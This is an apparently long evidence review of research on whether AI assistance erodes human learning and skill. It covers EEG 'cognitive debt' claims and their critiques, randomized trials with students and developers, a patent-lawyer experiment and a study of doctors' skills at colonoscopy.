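Some longer-term evidence comes from ordinary studying. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their AI use, describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with an adaptive tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on problems that AI can easily do, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered. This looks like a lasting drop in effort, but the students may have copied answers to save time without becoming any less patient.

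### The essay study and "cognitive debt"

The best-known claim that AI reduces mental effort comes from *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, an MIT Media Lab paper by Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025). The study ran for four sessions over four months. In the first three, 54 people wrote essays. One group of 18 used ChatGPT, another used a search engine, and the last used no tools. Eighteen participants returned for the fourth session, in which former ChatGPT users wrote without tools and people who had written without tools used ChatGPT.

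The researchers recorded participants' brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up electrical rhythms through electrodes on the scalp. Connectivity, a measure of how closely the signals at two electrodes are statistically linked, was strongest and most widespread in people who wrote without tools, intermediate in the search group and weakest in the ChatGPT group. ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them minutes after finishing.

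In the final session, the former ChatGPT users had weaker connectivity in the alpha and beta bands (brain rhythms of roughly 8 to 30 cycles a second), which the researchers interpreted as a sign of under-engagement. They took this as evidence of "cognitive debt", in which saving effort now weakens thinking or memory later.

Only the final session tests that idea. The first three measured assisted performance, and people who let a chatbot write their sentences would be expected to quote them less well than people who wrote their own. The final session has data from only 18 people, about half of whom were switching from writing unassisted to using the chatbot.

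The final session also lacks a comparison group that had written three essays alone and then wrote a fourth alone on a familiar topic. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comment on*, a detailed critique of the experiment, that participants had seen the essay prompts before. A familiar topic may take less thought, so lower connectivity could reflect practice rather than damage from ChatGPT.

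They first object to the sample size of 54. They calculate that the design would need about 159 people for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. That is a strict standard, but even the more common 80% would require roughly 100. Some comparisons by essay topic used only two to four essays per group.

Stanković and colleagues also question the EEG statistics. The analysis involved up to 1,000 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, that many tests would produce about 50 "significant" results by chance if there were no real effects, unless researchers correct for the number of tests. Kosmyna and colleagues mentioned a correction, but Stanković and colleagues found the description too vague to tell whether the correction was applied consistently.

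The paper counts a connection as "significant" when it is stronger in one group than in another, so having fewer of them does not mean a group's brain activity is weak in absolute terms. The pattern is also less consistent than the summary suggests. By the same counting method, the ChatGPT group seems to have had more connections than the no-tool group in the beta band, and it had stronger connectivity than the search group in some bands.

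The most serious inconsistency concerns memory in the final session. In the results section, former ChatGPT users quoted their essays more accurately than people who had just switched to ChatGPT, but in the discussion section they quoted them less accurately. If the results section is right, it would suggest that recall recovers when people write for themselves.

The finding of poorer quoting in the earlier sessions is better supported, since Stanković and colleagues accept that the ChatGPT group did significantly worse than both other groups. They doubt that quoting measures much, because reciting a sentence does not show that someone understands an argument. The original researchers also asked participants about their arguments, which would have been a better test, but did not report the answers. The search group quoted as well as the no-tool group (p = 1), so this measure does not support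 the idea that more outside help always means more cognitive debt.

Weaker connectivity is hard to interpret even when the measurement is sound. *The extended hollowed mind*, a review of AI's effects on learning, notes that reduced brain activity during AI use could mean either greater efficiency or less engagement. The review also describes the essay result as a reduction of up to 55% in cortical activity, which goes beyond what the EEG analysis measured. According to the team's project website, also called *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, they analysed connectivity and did not examine changes in signal power.

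The website describes the study more cautiously than much of the commentary does. It calls the findings preliminary and lists limits including a small sample from a few neighbouring universities, a single chatbot, and no separate analysis of planning and writing. Jones (2025), in *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, quotes an outside researcher, Makransky, who objects that real students would, and should, use AI differently. Evangelista (2026), in *Débito cognitivo ou déficit metodológico?*, argues that the study is flawed in both its technique and its idea of what cognition is.

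The critiques give reasons to doubt the results but no new data. A larger experiment could provide that data. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on cognitive effort and task performance*, a protocol published in 2025, describes a randomized experiment in which college students write an analytical essay alone in a noise-cancelling room, with automated scoring. The protocol reports no results, and its experiment is not a repeat of the four-session one. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, published in November 2026, still cites the original 54-person experiment for cognitive debt.

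The term "cognitive debt" has spread faster than the evidence for it, and its meaning has changed. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* traces the debt metaphor to Cunningham, who in 1992 compared shipping immature code to taking on debt because it saves time at first but slows later work. Choudhuri and colleagues, drawing on a survey of 299 science and engineering students, use "cognitive debt" for a cycle in which delegation weakens ability, which leads to more delegation. Storey uses it for a team's gradual loss of shared understanding of the software it maintains.

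*Cognitive Debt* (2026) presents a mathematical model that defines the debt as the gap between what a person's tasks demand and what she could do unaided. AI lets her sustain this gap, and she reduces it through deliberate practice, such as working out a result by hand. Using AI only as a tutor or checker does not count as handing work over if it makes her do the reasoning.

By this definition, debt can grow without any loss of skill. A junior analyst whose abilities stay the same takes on more debt if she starts using AI to produce forecasts she could not check or correct herself. EEG connectivity does not measure this gap between what she produces and what she can check or correct, but asking her to find the mistake in one of her forecasts would.

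## How AI help changes what students learn

Teachers set exercises for what students learn by doing them, so an AI assistant that writes the essay or solves the equation can defeat the purpose. The same assistant can also explain an idea in several different ways late at night, which few students could get from a teacher. Randomized experiments have found both losses and gains in what students can later do without AI, and the kind of help students had explains part of the difference.

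### What a finished answer leaves out

In one exercise from a trial at a Turkish high school, students had to find the equation of the line that passes through (−2, 3) and is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. A student who works alone has to remember that parallel lines have the same slope. She then rearranges the given equation to y = (2/3)x + 5/3 and sees that the slope is 2/3. Finally, she writes y − 3 = (2/3)(x + 2) and simplifies it to 2x − 3y + 13 = 0.

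Recalling the rule about slopes makes it easier to recall next time. Psychologists call this retrieval practice, and Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, cites a review of 50 classroom experiments that found consistent benefits. The student may also learn from a mistake. The teachers expected some students to read the slope as 2, the number in front of x. A student who does this gets the wrong line, and when she finds out why, she learns to rearrange the equation first.

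If she asks a chatbot for the answer instead, she can copy 2x − 3y + 13 = 0 onto her worksheet without recalling the rule or discovering that she misreads slopes. She will probably make that mistake for the first time in the exam.

A hint leaves more of the work to the student. In the Turkish trial, one version of the assistant was instructed to first ask what the student knew about the slopes of parallel lines, and to warn her if she mistakenly said that the slope was 2. She still has to remember the rule and correct her mistake, but she doesn't stay stuck.

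Hints can also give too little help. Fan describes a semester-long trial in which 329 students received different kinds of AI feedback. Students given specific directions had nearly three times the odds of revising their work as those given only prompts to reflect, and a mix of the two worked even better. Revising doesn't always lead to learning, but a novice who can't act on a hint gets no practice from it.

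### The trial in Turkish mathematics classes

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports the results of the Turkish trial of nearly a thousand students. In the autumn of 2023, about fifty classes in three grades had four 90-minute sessions on topics they had already covered. In each session, a teacher reviewed the topic, then students worked through practice problems and sat an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely matched a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

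The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to three conditions. Some classes practised with only their textbooks and notes. Others had GPT Base, a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4 that already contained the problem. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions to give hints but never the full solution. Teachers also gave it the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes.

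The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the average scores of students without AI and the estimated effect of each assistant. Adding the two together, on a scale from 0 to 100, produces these figures:

| Condition | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. These percentages are large partly because students scored low without AI. The exam loss was 5.4 points out of 100, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

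Students who used GPT Tutor scored 127% higher in practice than the textbook group, but about the same in the exam. The margin of error for the exam difference runs from about 3 points worse to 2 points better, so the tutor avoided most or all of the loss in exam scores. An assistant can therefore avoid harming students' learning without improving it.

When the researchers asked GPT-4 "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. But learning wrong methods from it does not seem to explain students' poor exam results, because flawed reasoning from GPT Base on a practice problem did not significantly worsen results on the matching exam problem. Most students in that group simply asked for the answer or repeated the question, and Bastani and colleagues conclude that they used GPT Base as a "crutch". If so, the much more accurate models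 available now would not prevent the loss in exam performance, and they would make copying more rewarding.

This explanation is plausible but not certain. For problems that GPT Base always solved correctly, the estimated loss in the same analysis is 3.5 points, which is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor gave hints and had the correct solutions, and the trial cannot show how much each difference contributed.

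Students misjudged how the AI had affected their learning. Those who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam. Such misjudgments make it hard for students to correct their own habits. Each exam came right after practice, so the trial doesn't show whether the loss lasted.

### A surprise test after 45 days

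Barcaui randomly assigned 120 business undergraduates at a Brazilian university to study topics in artificial intelligence either with ChatGPT or without any AI. They had two weeks to prepare a ten-minute presentation for a small group of classmates. About 45 days after that, he invited them to a follow-up session without saying what it was for and gave them a test of 20 multiple-choice questions.

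The ChatGPT group answered 57.5% correctly and the other group 68.5%, an effect size of 0.68. Only 85 of the 120 students took the test, and the true effect could be from 0.24 to 1.12. The loss is larger than in the Turkish trial, but the sample is much smaller.

The ChatGPT group had also studied for less time, an average of 3.2 hours compared with 5.8. When Barcaui adjusted for study time, the gap shrank from 1.1 points out of 10 to 0.65, so shorter study seems to account for about 40% of the gap. The adjustment is approximate because students chose how long to study and estimated the hours themselves. The remaining gap might come from shallower work, as Barcaui believes, or from differences in motivation that study time does not capture.

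The design has other weaknesses. Barcaui did not check whether students in the no-AI group actually avoided AI, although any who used it would probably have made the gap look smaller. He also did not test the students when they finished studying. His graph shows the ChatGPT group forgetting faster, but he assumed that both groups started at 100%. The ChatGPT group may have forgotten more, or they may have learned less in the first place. Reviewing the material later would help students who had forgotten it, but would do less for those who never understood it.

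Another experiment, led by a different researcher named Fan, studied how students work while using AI by randomly assigning 117 university students to write an essay with ChatGPT or with other kinds of support. According to Fan's review, the ChatGPT users wrote better essays, but their gains in knowledge and their ability to apply it elsewhere did not detectably differ. Records of their work showed less metacognition, which means watching, judging and adjusting one's own thinking, and the researchers called this "metacognitive laziness".

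The name suggests more harm than the team found. The students who used ChatGPT checked their own work less, but they did not learn measurably less. The study was too small to settle whether using ChatGPT reduced learning. Even if the 117 students had been in just two equal groups, the effect would have had to be about half a standard deviation for the researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

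### Millions of exercises on a learning platform

The Turkish and Brazilian trials each covered only a few hours of study. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) looked for an effect in ordinary studying in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, the analysis of 3.2 million exercises that *PAUSE* described. The data run from 2015 to 2025 and come from ALEKS, a mathematics platform that adapts to each student. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

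The platform's records do not show who used AI, so the researchers compared two types of problem. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot in seconds. A graph problem requires them to read a plot and manipulate it on the screen, which is harder to hand over. Changes in the platform or in the student population should affect both types, while ChatGPT should mainly affect word problems. The researchers therefore estimated how the difference between the two changed after ChatGPT's release in late 2022:

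average log time = topic effect + quarter effect + β × (word problem) × (quarters since release)

The topic effect accounts for some topics taking longer than others, and the quarter effect accounts for anything that changed for everyone at once. β is the extra change in time on word problems with each quarter. For college students it was −0.0284, which adds up to a fall of about 27% over eleven quarters (e^(11 × −0.0284) ≈ 0.73). The fall was 31% among high-school students and 9% among middle-school students, and there was no detectable change in Grade 5. This fits the idea that older students study more independently and have easier access to chatbots.

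The strongest evidence that AI caused the change comes from comparing supervised and unsupervised tests. Colleges use a related ALEKS test to place new students in mathematics courses, and some students take it under supervision while others take it at home. The time spent on word problems fell by about 12% relative to graph problems in unsupervised tests, but did not change in supervised ones. If students had simply become faster at word problems, they would have been faster under supervision too.

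The researchers measured learning with questions that the test had assigned at random, so that its usual adaptation to each student could not distort the results. In supervised tests, the odds of answering word problems correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems over the eleven quarters. A student who would otherwise have had a 60% chance of getting a question right would have about a 53% chance. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%.

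The 3.2 million exercises measure only how long students took. The finding about learning depends on 6,698 answers, and the 25% fall could plausibly be as small as 2% or as large as 44%. The exercises and tests also come from different groups of students, so nobody can check whether a student who used AI on her homework then got a test question wrong.

Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI could explain why results fell under supervision and rose without it. But the two changes could have separate causes. If students' reading had been getting worse since the pandemic, they would do worse on word problems in supervised tests, and if they also used AI in unsupervised tests, they would do better there. The data would then look much the same even if studying with AI had done no harm. The evidence that students spend less effort on problems they can give to a chatbot is therefore stronger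 than the evidence that they learn less as a result.

Rismanchian told FutureEd, an American education think tank, that the same thing might be happening in writing and science, but this is a guess because the study covers only mathematics. Graph problems are becoming easier to hand over to AI as systems get better at reading images and operating web browsers, so the same comparison will be less useful in future.

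### Experiments in which students learned more

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that an ordinary chatbot can help students learn. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, a selective US college, up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR and write an essay of about 500 words. Half the computer rooms, chosen at random, allowed any AI tool and provided a ChatGPT account. The others allowed websites and readings but no AI.

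Everyone then took a short test without help. Students in the AI rooms scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. The difference was 0.28 standard deviations, which would put the average AI student at about the 61st percentile of the other group. A week later, both groups took a longer, unannounced test on the same topic. The AI group was still ahead by 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). The AI group also wrote slightly better essays than the others when working without AI.

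These figures come from the October 2026 version. In March, Contractor and Reyes reported a gain of 0.25 standard deviations immediately and 0.27 a week later, which suggested that none of the gain had faded. The revised figures suggest that some of it faded, although the difference between the two tests could be due to chance.

Some of the immediate gain may also come from cheating. Students in the AI rooms broke the test rules more often, and the share who admitted it afterwards was 9.6 percentage points higher. Excluding everyone who admitted it reduced the immediate effect to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the test a week later, so that result is more trustworthy in this respect, though less precise.

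Both groups spent about the same total time on the task, but the AI group spent a smaller share of it writing and a larger share reading and searching for information. The AI group also enjoyed the work more. The students without AI thought AI would have raised their scores on the later test by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the actual gain.

AI tutors built for teaching can do better. Riva and colleagues describe an experiment by Kestin and colleagues in which 194 physics undergraduates used an AI tutor and attended an active-learning class, where students solve and discuss problems instead of listening to a lecture. Each student did both, on different topics, so the researchers could compare students with themselves (a crossover trial). Students learned more with the tutor, and in less time, even though a well-run class is a tougher comparison than a textbook. But the researchers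 had designed the tutor on the same teaching principles as the class, so the result is weak evidence of what students learn when they use a chatbot on their own.

Contractor and Reyes also collected 14 comparable experiments. Each had to randomize at least 50 students, compare AI help with no AI, and test the students without AI. The average effect was a gain of 0.19 standard deviations (uncertainty range 0.08 to 0.29). The table below shows seven of the 14. Several tried two versions of the AI help.

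| Students and subject | AI help | Effect on unaided test (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| 839 Turkish high-school students, mathematics | Open chatbot | −0.19 |
| | Tutor that gave hints | −0.01 |
| 275 students in Munich, programming | ChatGPT | −0.01 |
| | Tutor that guided them | −0.07 |
| 334 students in Berlin, economics | Tutor available throughout | 0.34 |
| | Tutor available after ten minutes | 0.13 |
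| 572 students in Nottingham, Esperanto | ChatGPT | 0.04 |
| | ChatGPT with written advice on using it | −0.12 |
| 95 undergraduates, construction engineering | Open assistant | 0.09 |
| | Assistant with a set sequence of prompts | 0.86 |
| 759 Nigerian secondary-school students, English | Chatbot in classes led by a teacher | 0.24 |
| 1,423 pupils in Sierra Leone, mathematics | Guided tutor in half of weekly lessons | 0.26 |

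The average is probably a little too high. Every effect above 0.4 standard deviations came from a study with fewer than 200 students, while the effects in the four studies with more than 500 ranged from −0.19 to 0.26. This pattern is a typical sign of publication bias, in which small studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published. Barcaui's experiment is not among the 14, though it seems to meet the criteria and would have lowered the average.

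In the Nigerian trial, by De Simone and colleagues, students practised English with Microsoft's Copilot in teacher-guided after-school classes. They did better on English tests afterwards, and their results in the school's regular end-of-term exam rose by 0.21 standard deviations. Because the researchers did not write that exam, the gain is less likely to come from practising the right kind of question. The comparison group had neither AI nor equally long classes, so some of the gain may come from the extra hours and the teacher's help.

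Comparing the gains of Nigerian students who attended different numbers of sessions might show whether the benefit levels off. But students who attended more may also differ in other ways that affect their gains, so researchers would have to randomly assign how many sessions each student is offered.

### Answers, explanations and guidance

Contractor and Reyes read students' ChatGPT conversations. About 61% of the students who used it had only worked with it, for example by asking it to explain ideas, and 9% had only had it do the work for them. The rest had mostly done both. Those who delegated submitted much better essays than students without AI, but a week later the advantage had disappeared. They also scored 0.24 standard deviations below students without AI on tests, while students who had asked for explanations scored 0.24 above.

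About 70 students used the ChatGPT accounts, and the group that only delegated had roughly six people, so its lower test score could easily be due to chance (p = 0.54). Students also chose how to use the assistant, as did people in the fraction experiments, where those who asked for answers later did worse than those who asked for hints.

Contractor and Reyes explain the pattern with a small mathematical model. A student learns from reading and from writing, and she makes an effort both because she values knowledge and because she wants a good essay. Without AI, the knowledge she ends up with is:

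K = μω_K(θ_r² + θ_w²) + μω_Q[θ_w + φ(θ_r² + θ_w²)]

Here θ_r and θ_w are how much she learns per unit of effort in reading and writing, ω_K and ω_Q are how much she values knowledge and a good essay, φ is how much her knowledge improves the essay, and μ is how easily she makes an effort. The first term is what she learns for its own sake, and the second is what she learns because she wants a good essay.

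If φ is 0.5 and everything else is 1, the student learns 4 units of knowledge, 2 from each term. If a chatbot writes the essay, her own effort no longer improves it, so the second term disappears and she learns only 2 units. To offset this loss, the chatbot's explanations would have to make each unit of reading about 73% more productive. A student who values knowledge four times as much would learn 8 units instead of 10, a loss of a fifth rather than half.

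In the model, therefore, the students who care least about a subject lose most by delegating and are also the most likely to delegate. The model may also help explain the good results at Middlebury, where the researchers paid students in lottery tickets for correct test answers as well as for good essays, whereas homework often rewards only the finished essay. The model does not prove any of this, because it assumes that explanations help and that delegation removes the reason to try.

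Experiments that steer randomly chosen students towards one kind of AI use provide better evidence, and Contractor and Reyes found six. In four, students learned more when the design pushed them to do more of the work themselves. The gains were 0.18 standard deviations in the Turkish trial, 0.78 with the set sequence of prompts in construction engineering, 0.22 from written guidance in one study and 0.13 to 0.14 from required note-taking in another. In one of the other two, in Munich, students learned no more from the tutor that guided them than from ChatGPT. In the other, in Nottingham, written advice made students paste fewer questions into the AI but did not improve their exam results.

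Students do not always learn more by struggling before they get help. In Berlin, students who could use the tutor from the start gained more than those who first had to read alone for ten minutes, although the result for the delayed group is too imprecise to show that the delay did harm. A tutor that answers questions about a textbook may be useful as soon as a student is confused.

Complete explanations, not just hints, can teach students who read them. In a 2024 study of 274 people, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, mathematics help written by ChatGPT produced learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% without help. Gains from help written by human tutors were not reliably different from gains from ChatGPT's help. Explanations do harm mainly when students skip them and copy the last line, which is easier in a chat window than on a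 page they have to work through.

Microsoft, which sells AI assistants to schools, reached a similar view in its evidence review, *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025). It warns that general-purpose chatbots can harm critical thinking when students use them without guidance. Guidance seems sensible, but the six experiments suggest that its effect depends on the details. Written advice and purpose-built tutors each helped in one trial and made no clear difference in another.

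### Study time, test timing and starting level

AI can change how much students learn in an hour and how many hours they study. Contractor and Reyes kept study time almost constant, and their students gained. Barcaui let students decide how long to study, and the ChatGPT group studied for 45% less time and learned less. Students on ALEKS also chose how long to study, and they spent less time on the problems that AI could do. Because many students use AI to save time, Contractor and Reyes do not claim that its widespread use will raise learning overall.

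A student who learns slightly less about one topic but spends the two hours she saves on another may learn more overall. None of these experiments measured what students did with the time they saved.

Study time does not explain every result. The Turkish students did worse even though their sessions were a fixed length. In Nottingham, students practised for about 20 minutes whether or not they had AI, but those with AI attempted fewer questions. The number of problems a student works through may matter more than the time spent.

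Test timing does not clearly explain why results differ between studies. In 13 of the 14 experiments that Contractor and Reyes collected, the only unaided test came at the end of the study period. The Middlebury gain shrank over a week, which would fit the idea that AI makes learning easier but less durable. But in the remaining experiment, young programmers who had learned with an AI coding assistant did about as well on the immediate test as those who had learned without one, and slightly better a week later. Barcaui's large loss after 45 days could come from forgetting or from weaker learning at the start. To separate the two, researchers would have to test the same students on the day they finish, a week later and several months later.

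A 2026 meta-analysis, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found no significant differences by discipline, type of test, length of the study, type of task or version of the model. Subgroups in a meta-analysis are often too small to reveal a real difference, so these factors may still matter. But the results suggest that a simple rule, such as "AI helps with essays and harms mathematics", won't be reliable.

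The studies give little sign that stronger students benefit more from AI, though they might ask better questions. The Middlebury students may have been unusually good at learning with AI, since their average SAT score was 1386 out of 1600 and more than 80% of students at the college already used it. But within that group, AI mainly helped students in the middle of the range and made little difference at the top or bottom. In the Turkish trial, Bastani and colleagues found little or no evidence that AI affected some kinds of students more than others. Barcaui found no clear link between students' previous experience with AI and how much they remembered.

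The Turkish trial shows how AI can hide differences in ability. Both assistants narrowed the gap between weak and strong students during practice, but the gap was about as wide as usual in the exam. A teacher who looked only at the practice scores would have thought the weaker students were catching up.

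## How AI help changes professional skill

Employers mostly pay for finished work, so a worker's skill can change for months before anyone tests it. Professionals already have skills when they start using an AI assistant, so unlike most students, they can lose an ability as well as fail to gain one.

### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Riva and colleagues summarise an article on medical education in which Ke and colleagues (2026) apply the distinction between deskilling and never-skilling to doctors. Ke and colleagues use the term "false proficiency" for good AI-assisted work that can hide a gap in competence.

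Suppose a hospital installs software that reads X-rays before its staff do. A radiologist with twenty years' experience may get worse at reading them without it, and she could find out by comparing her results with her earlier ones. A trainee who has always had the software has no earlier results to compare with, and she will probably improve every year anyway. The hospital could find out what she is missing only by comparing her with trainees who learned without the software, and after a few years there may not be any.

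The radiologist can also catch software mistakes that the trainee doesn't yet know enough to spot. She knows what a fracture looks like and can overrule a wrong reading, at least until her skill fades. But she has more skill to lose, and she may not notice the loss because she remembers being good at the job.

### Learning a new tool at work

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 developers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code that helps Python programs do several things at once. More than half of the developers had been coding for at least seven years.

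Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. One was a timer that printed each second while other functions ran, and the other retrieved records and handled missing ones. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the complete solution if asked. Both groups then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group averaged about 50% and the other group 67% (d = 0.74), which puts the average AI user at about the 23rd percentile of the other group. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, so the often-repeated figure of 17 may be slightly too high. With 26 people in each group, the true effect size could plausibly be between about 0.2 and 1.3.

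The AI group took about 23 minutes and the group without AI about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). But four people in the group without AI ran out of time on the second program, while everyone with AI finished, so the measured difference understates the AI's advantage.

The result also depends on the task. In a pilot with 20 people, the AI group was clearly faster, partly because those without AI got stuck on Python syntax unrelated to Trio. Shen and Tamkin then added syntax hints to the main experiment, which made it a fairer test of learning Trio but removed some of the work that an assistant does best. Some participants also spent up to 11 minutes writing questions, which might not be necessary with a present-day coding agent. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to save more time and harm learning more, but they didn't test any.

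The quiz covered debugging, reading code and understanding concepts. The gap was widest on debugging and narrowest on reading code. Participants without AI had run into more errors while programming and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they got better at finding errors. They also felt that they had learned more, so the developers in this study judged AI's effect on their learning more accurately than the Turkish students who used GPT Base. The comparison between types of question was not part of the registered plan, so it is less certain than the overall result.

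Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six patterns:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
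| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 33%, while the 12 in the last three averaged 69%, about the same as those who worked without AI. Developers may be able to use an assistant without learning less if they ask it to explain things, but these averages don't establish that.

The data are too weak to show that these patterns of use affect learning. Participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who kept asking it to fix their code may have been struggling with Trio from the start. Shen and Tamkin also used the quiz results to sort the patterns into high-scoring and low-scoring groups, which guaranteed a large gap between the two. The 86% comes from two people. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, says the analysis does not establish a causal link.

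The researchers paid participants a flat $150, told them to work as fast as they could, and quizzed them straight after the programming. Developers who expected to use Trio for the next year might have tried harder to understand it. But many people at work are also in a hurry, and they aren't quizzed on what they learned.

Some professionals use AI to do work they have never learned to do and don't intend to learn. Shen and Tamkin cite Wiles and colleagues, who compared AI to an "exoskeleton" for management consultants without technical training. The consultants could do data science tasks with AI, but not after they lost access to it. This is not deskilling, since they didn't have those abilities before. Whether it is a problem depends on whether their employer believes they can do the work without AI.

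Experience may affect who learns while using AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI reliance improved more slowly, except those who had been on teams for the main international student contests. But among the newer users who reached the university contest, where they competed without AI, those whose practice had shifted most towards AI tended to do better.

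Elite programmers may still be vulnerable to the harm. People must be able to program without AI to reach a contest that bans it, so anyone who had used AI instead of practising would probably have failed to qualify. The contest may select people who use AI well rather than protect them from the harm.

### Patent lawyers with and without experience

*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) used a longer experiment to test whether beginners and experienced professionals learn different amounts from working with AI. The experiment lasted three months and included 133 patent lawyers at 11 American law firms. A patent's claims define what the inventor owns, so one careless word can make a patent much less valuable.

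Most of the method details below come from a Korean summary by Park (2026), *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*. The researchers randomly gave 90 of the 133 patent lawyers an AI writing tool from Google, which could rewrite passages, add text, give feedback and look for inconsistencies. The other 43 kept using their usual legal software. The researchers counted lawyers with at least seven years' experience as senior.

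After about 10 days and again after about 90, the lawyers drafted part of a patent for an imaginary invention. Those in the AI group could use the tool. Attorneys at a separate firm, who didn't know which lawyers had used AI, graded the drafts on criteria such as technical accuracy and whether the patent would hold up in court.

The AI group's drafts were better by 0.34 standard deviations the first time and 0.38 the second, and juniors gained more than seniors. The benefit therefore lasted three months, but it is difficult to say whether it grew, because the second invention was different and harder.

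At the end of the three months, the lawyers also corrected a patent draft without AI. The draft was full of mistakes, including words such as "must" and "essential", which can needlessly narrow what a patent covers. Senior lawyers who had worked with AI did 0.45 standard deviations better than seniors who had not. Junior lawyers who had worked with AI did no better on average than other juniors. Autor and Rodchenko add in *Does better work always mean better workers?*, Google Research's account of the experiment, that more of the juniors who had worked with AI got high scores, and more got low scores, than other juniors.

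In *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Autor called AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer". With AI, junior lawyers' drafts came closer to the seniors', but the seniors pulled ahead in what they could do without it. Autor said this was because only lawyers who already understood the basics could use AI to improve their skills. A senior lawyer can see why an AI suggestion is better or worse than what she would have written, while a junior may only see that it sounds good.

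On average, juniors who worked with AI did no better or worse than juniors who drafted by hand for three months. This result isn't evidence of never-skilling, because if AI had stopped the juniors who used it from learning, they should have fallen behind.

Even this is uncertain, because only 24 juniors completed the unassisted task and just 7 of those had worked without AI. Based on group sizes alone, the margin of error for the juniors is roughly ±0.9 standard deviations, so AI could have helped or harmed them considerably without the experiment detecting it. For the 67 seniors, it is about ±0.5, slightly more than their estimated gain. Adjusting for differences between lawyers may have made the researchers' results more precise, but the contrast between seniors and juniors is still much less certain than the improvement in the drafts.

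About a third of the lawyers didn't complete the unassisted task. The share was almost the same in both groups, which is reassuring, but different kinds of lawyers could have dropped out of each. The pre-registration, AEA RCT Registry's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, describes lawyers drafting and critiquing patents twice, three months apart, but Park lists only one unassisted critique, at the end. Without an earlier score, the researchers cannot measure how much each lawyer improved, and a few unusually good juniors in the group without AI could distort the comparison.

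The task may also have favoured seniors because correcting other people's drafts is a normal part of their job. Juniors mostly write drafts, so they could have learned something about drafting that this test didn't measure. The draft that everyone corrected was also AI-generated, so lawyers who had spent three months reading AI text may simply have known what to look for, which is a useful skill but narrower than legal judgment.

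According to Lichtenberg, Google conducted and paid for the study, Autor's six co-authors work for the company, and the law firms all do patent work for it. Independent graders make it harder for these ties to bias the scores, and Google gains little from a finding that its tool did not help junior lawyers learn.

In the American Arbitration Association podcast *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, law professor Daniel Schwarcz describes a randomized trial in which law students who used AI early in a legal analysis did better later, even without it. If the later steps built on the earlier ones, AI may have given them a better start on that problem rather than more skill. Still, this trial and the patent trial make it hard to argue that AI always holds beginners back.

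### Whether experts lose skills they already have

None of these experiments shows an expert becoming worse at familiar work. The best-known evidence that this happens comes from Polish doctors who perform colonoscopies, using a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some growths, called adenomas, can become cancerous, so doctors try to find and remove them early.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, 795 before their clinics introduced AI and 648 afterwards. According to Riva and colleagues, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the first group and 22.4% of the second, a fall of about a fifth. If adenomas were equally common in both groups, this fall would mean that doctors missed adenomas in about 39 of the 648 people.

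A fall that large is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The margin of error is about 4.5 points either way if every examination is treated as independent, but it may be wider because each doctor performed many examinations.

The doctors may have come to rely on the software to spot growths and stopped looking as carefully. But the study had no comparison group of clinics that never introduced AI, so other changes at the same time, such as different patients or busier doctors, could also explain the fall.

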